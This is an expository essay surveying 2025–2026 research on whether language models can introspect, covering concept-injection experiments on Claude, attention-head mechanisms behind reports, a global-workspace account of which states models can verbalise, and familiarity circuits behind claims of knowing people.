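Lindsey tested whether models can detect a state that no one could guess from the text. He recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for many other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

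He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last requirement rules out answers in which the model could have inferred the thought from its own words, such as a mention of bread. Across 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect an injected thought.

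The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that injecting a concept doesn't simply make the model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model might claim to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept, by inviting it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

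Models also failed at this task in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Some versions of Claude with less training to refuse requests often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Opus 4.1 also reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with a strong injection in a random direction, and the concepts it named followed no discernible pattern. It may have noticed something unusual and made up the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that when models detect an injection, they generally register that something changed but not what the change is about.

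In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but supplied the answer "bread" himself. When he asked if it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it explained why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, didn't have the same effect. So the model's judgement that it had meant the word depended on an earlier internal state, but its explanation was confabulated. People in the choice-blindness experiments also explained choices they hadn't made, but no one had manipulated their internal states beforehand.

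### How a change inside becomes a report

Critics have proposed simpler explanations of these results, and *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. Singh and colleagues argue that a general anomaly detector would produce the same behaviour, and Hahami and colleagues found that some apparent detection comes from a general shift towards answering yes.

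Zou and colleagues designed a task that a model couldn't pass just by saying yes. They showed three open models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. Each model had to name the right label or say "none", and the researchers counted only the first piece of text it produced.

| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Said "none" when there was no injection |
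|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. But the researchers had chosen the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would do with concepts chosen at random. The false alarm rate also varied greatly. When the labels were digits in a random order, LLaMA named a word in 87% of the trials without an injection.

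Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the models responsible, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. They found that 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% or 4% of the total, affected whether the model reported an injection at all. They call these gate heads. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, affected which word the model named. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, the models tended to name that word instead, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

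Resetting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection made the models more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still carried information about the location. A model can therefore answer "none" while containing information about a change, so that answer is weak evidence that nothing happened.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the attention heads that detected injected changes also contributed moderately when models reported their own natural activations. This is some evidence against the possibility that models might notice artificial disturbances, such as injected patterns, in ways that don't help them report their ordinary states. Tang and colleagues had trained these models to make such reports, and they draw no conclusion about privileged access in models without that training.

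In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied why some models report their states accurately when others don't, using random preferences like those in Plunkett's earlier experiment. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is shopping for a washing machine. They never trained it to describe the preferences behind the choices.

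Early in training, the model's choices correlated strongly with the intended preferences (0.82), but its descriptions of its preferences correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. In the meantime, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this move made the information available to the model's existing machinery for putting things into words. In support of this, a smaller model that had described its preferences badly did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

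They also compared the parts of a model that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for describing, in 32 pairs of models trained on the same characters. The overlap was greater in the accurate models (0.34, where 1 is complete overlap) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). Such a test could help identify trustworthy reports without checking their content. But an average difference between two groups of specially trained models doesn't show that the test would work on a single report by a commercial chatbot.

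### Which states can reach words

If the location of information affects whether a model can report it, some states may be much easier to report than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, who can put into words only a small fraction of what their brains are doing. You can describe your plan for dinner but not how your brain keeps you upright. We can also control the thoughts we can describe and use them for deliberate reasoning, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

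Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division inside language models. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes their tool, the Jacobian lens, which measures how an activation pattern affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. The lens identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations are also available for reasoning and flexible use, while most of the model's processing is automatic and inaccessible.

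The researchers took the idea of a workspace from a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the reportable representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and the researchers revised it partly in response to their questions.

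This could explain why a model describes some of its work correctly but not the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of "about 92" for 36 + 59 may never have been in a form that it could put into words. But a model that can put a representation into words still may not be able to report it *as its own state*. It may say "Texas" in an answer about Dallas without being able to say that it was thinking about Texas. Lindsey's example of "love" shows the same limitation.

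### "I know her"

Models also have to judge what they know. Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, also traced how it answers questions about people. It says "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, it says that it can't find a record of him.

The researchers found that the model's tendency to say it can't answer is active by default. A familiar name activates features that mark it as known, and these suppress the default, so the model answers. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model fairly consistently said he played chess.

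The circuit can also misfire without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default. Lindsey notes that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. He concludes that a model can answer questions about its own knowledge in this way without introspecting on its activations.

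People have a similar sense of familiarity. You may see a woman at a party, feel sure you know her, and be unable to say who she is. The feeling is useful because it is usually right, but having it isn't the same as knowing her. For a model, "I know her" can mean at most "I know who she is". Knowing requires being right, so the familiarity circuit alone can't make this claim true. If the circuit were switched on artificially, a model that said it knew who Michael Batkin was would be wrong.

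The opposite error is also possible. If researchers suppressed the familiarity signal for Michael Jordan, the model might say it didn't know who he was, even though everything it had learned about him remained in its weights. Most people would say the model knew but couldn't retrieve the information, as when someone momentarily forgets a colleague's name.

"I know who she is" meets the grounding condition if it describes the familiarity of the name, because the report changes when the familiarity signal changes. If it describes the stored facts about the person, it is connected to them only indirectly, since the signal can be on when the facts are missing. The signal is still good evidence that the model has such facts, because a model trained on many mentions of a name has usually learned something about the person.

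An outsider who checks how often a name appears on the web might judge a model's knowledge almost as well as the model itself can. To show privileged access, the model would have to judge more accurately than such an outsider. Binder and colleagues mention one earlier study, by Kadavath and colleagues, that tested whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than other models can. The results were mixed but generally positive.

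### What a correct detection supports

When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reports a thought about bread, Lindsey's controls make a lucky guess very unlikely. The inner-cause claim is then true of the *report*, because a state that represents bread helped to produce it. The discrete-state claim also gets some support, because the researchers could add that state on its own. But the state is a concept and needn't be part of any belief about bread.

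How much to trust the next such report depends partly on how common injections are. A model with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 37% of the time, so finding none doesn't rule out that rate. Suppose the rate is 1% and the model correctly reports 20% of injections. If half of all trials include an injection, about 95% of the model's reports will be right. If only one conversation in a thousand includes anything comparable, only about 2% will be right.

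Success at one kind of report may not carry over to another. Lindsey found that detecting injected thoughts worked best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network, but that the test with the planted answer worked best at an earlier layer, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own short answers, but the models did not consistently improve on most other tests of self-knowledge. The overlap that Tang and colleagues found suggests that some abilities do carry over, but finding out which would require testing each kind of report.

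The same caution applies within a single answer. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text written in capital letters, the model said it noticed a thought related to loudness or shouting, which seemed "overly intense". The experiment supports the report of a thought about loudness or shouting, but it didn't test whether anything inside the model corresponded to "overly intense".
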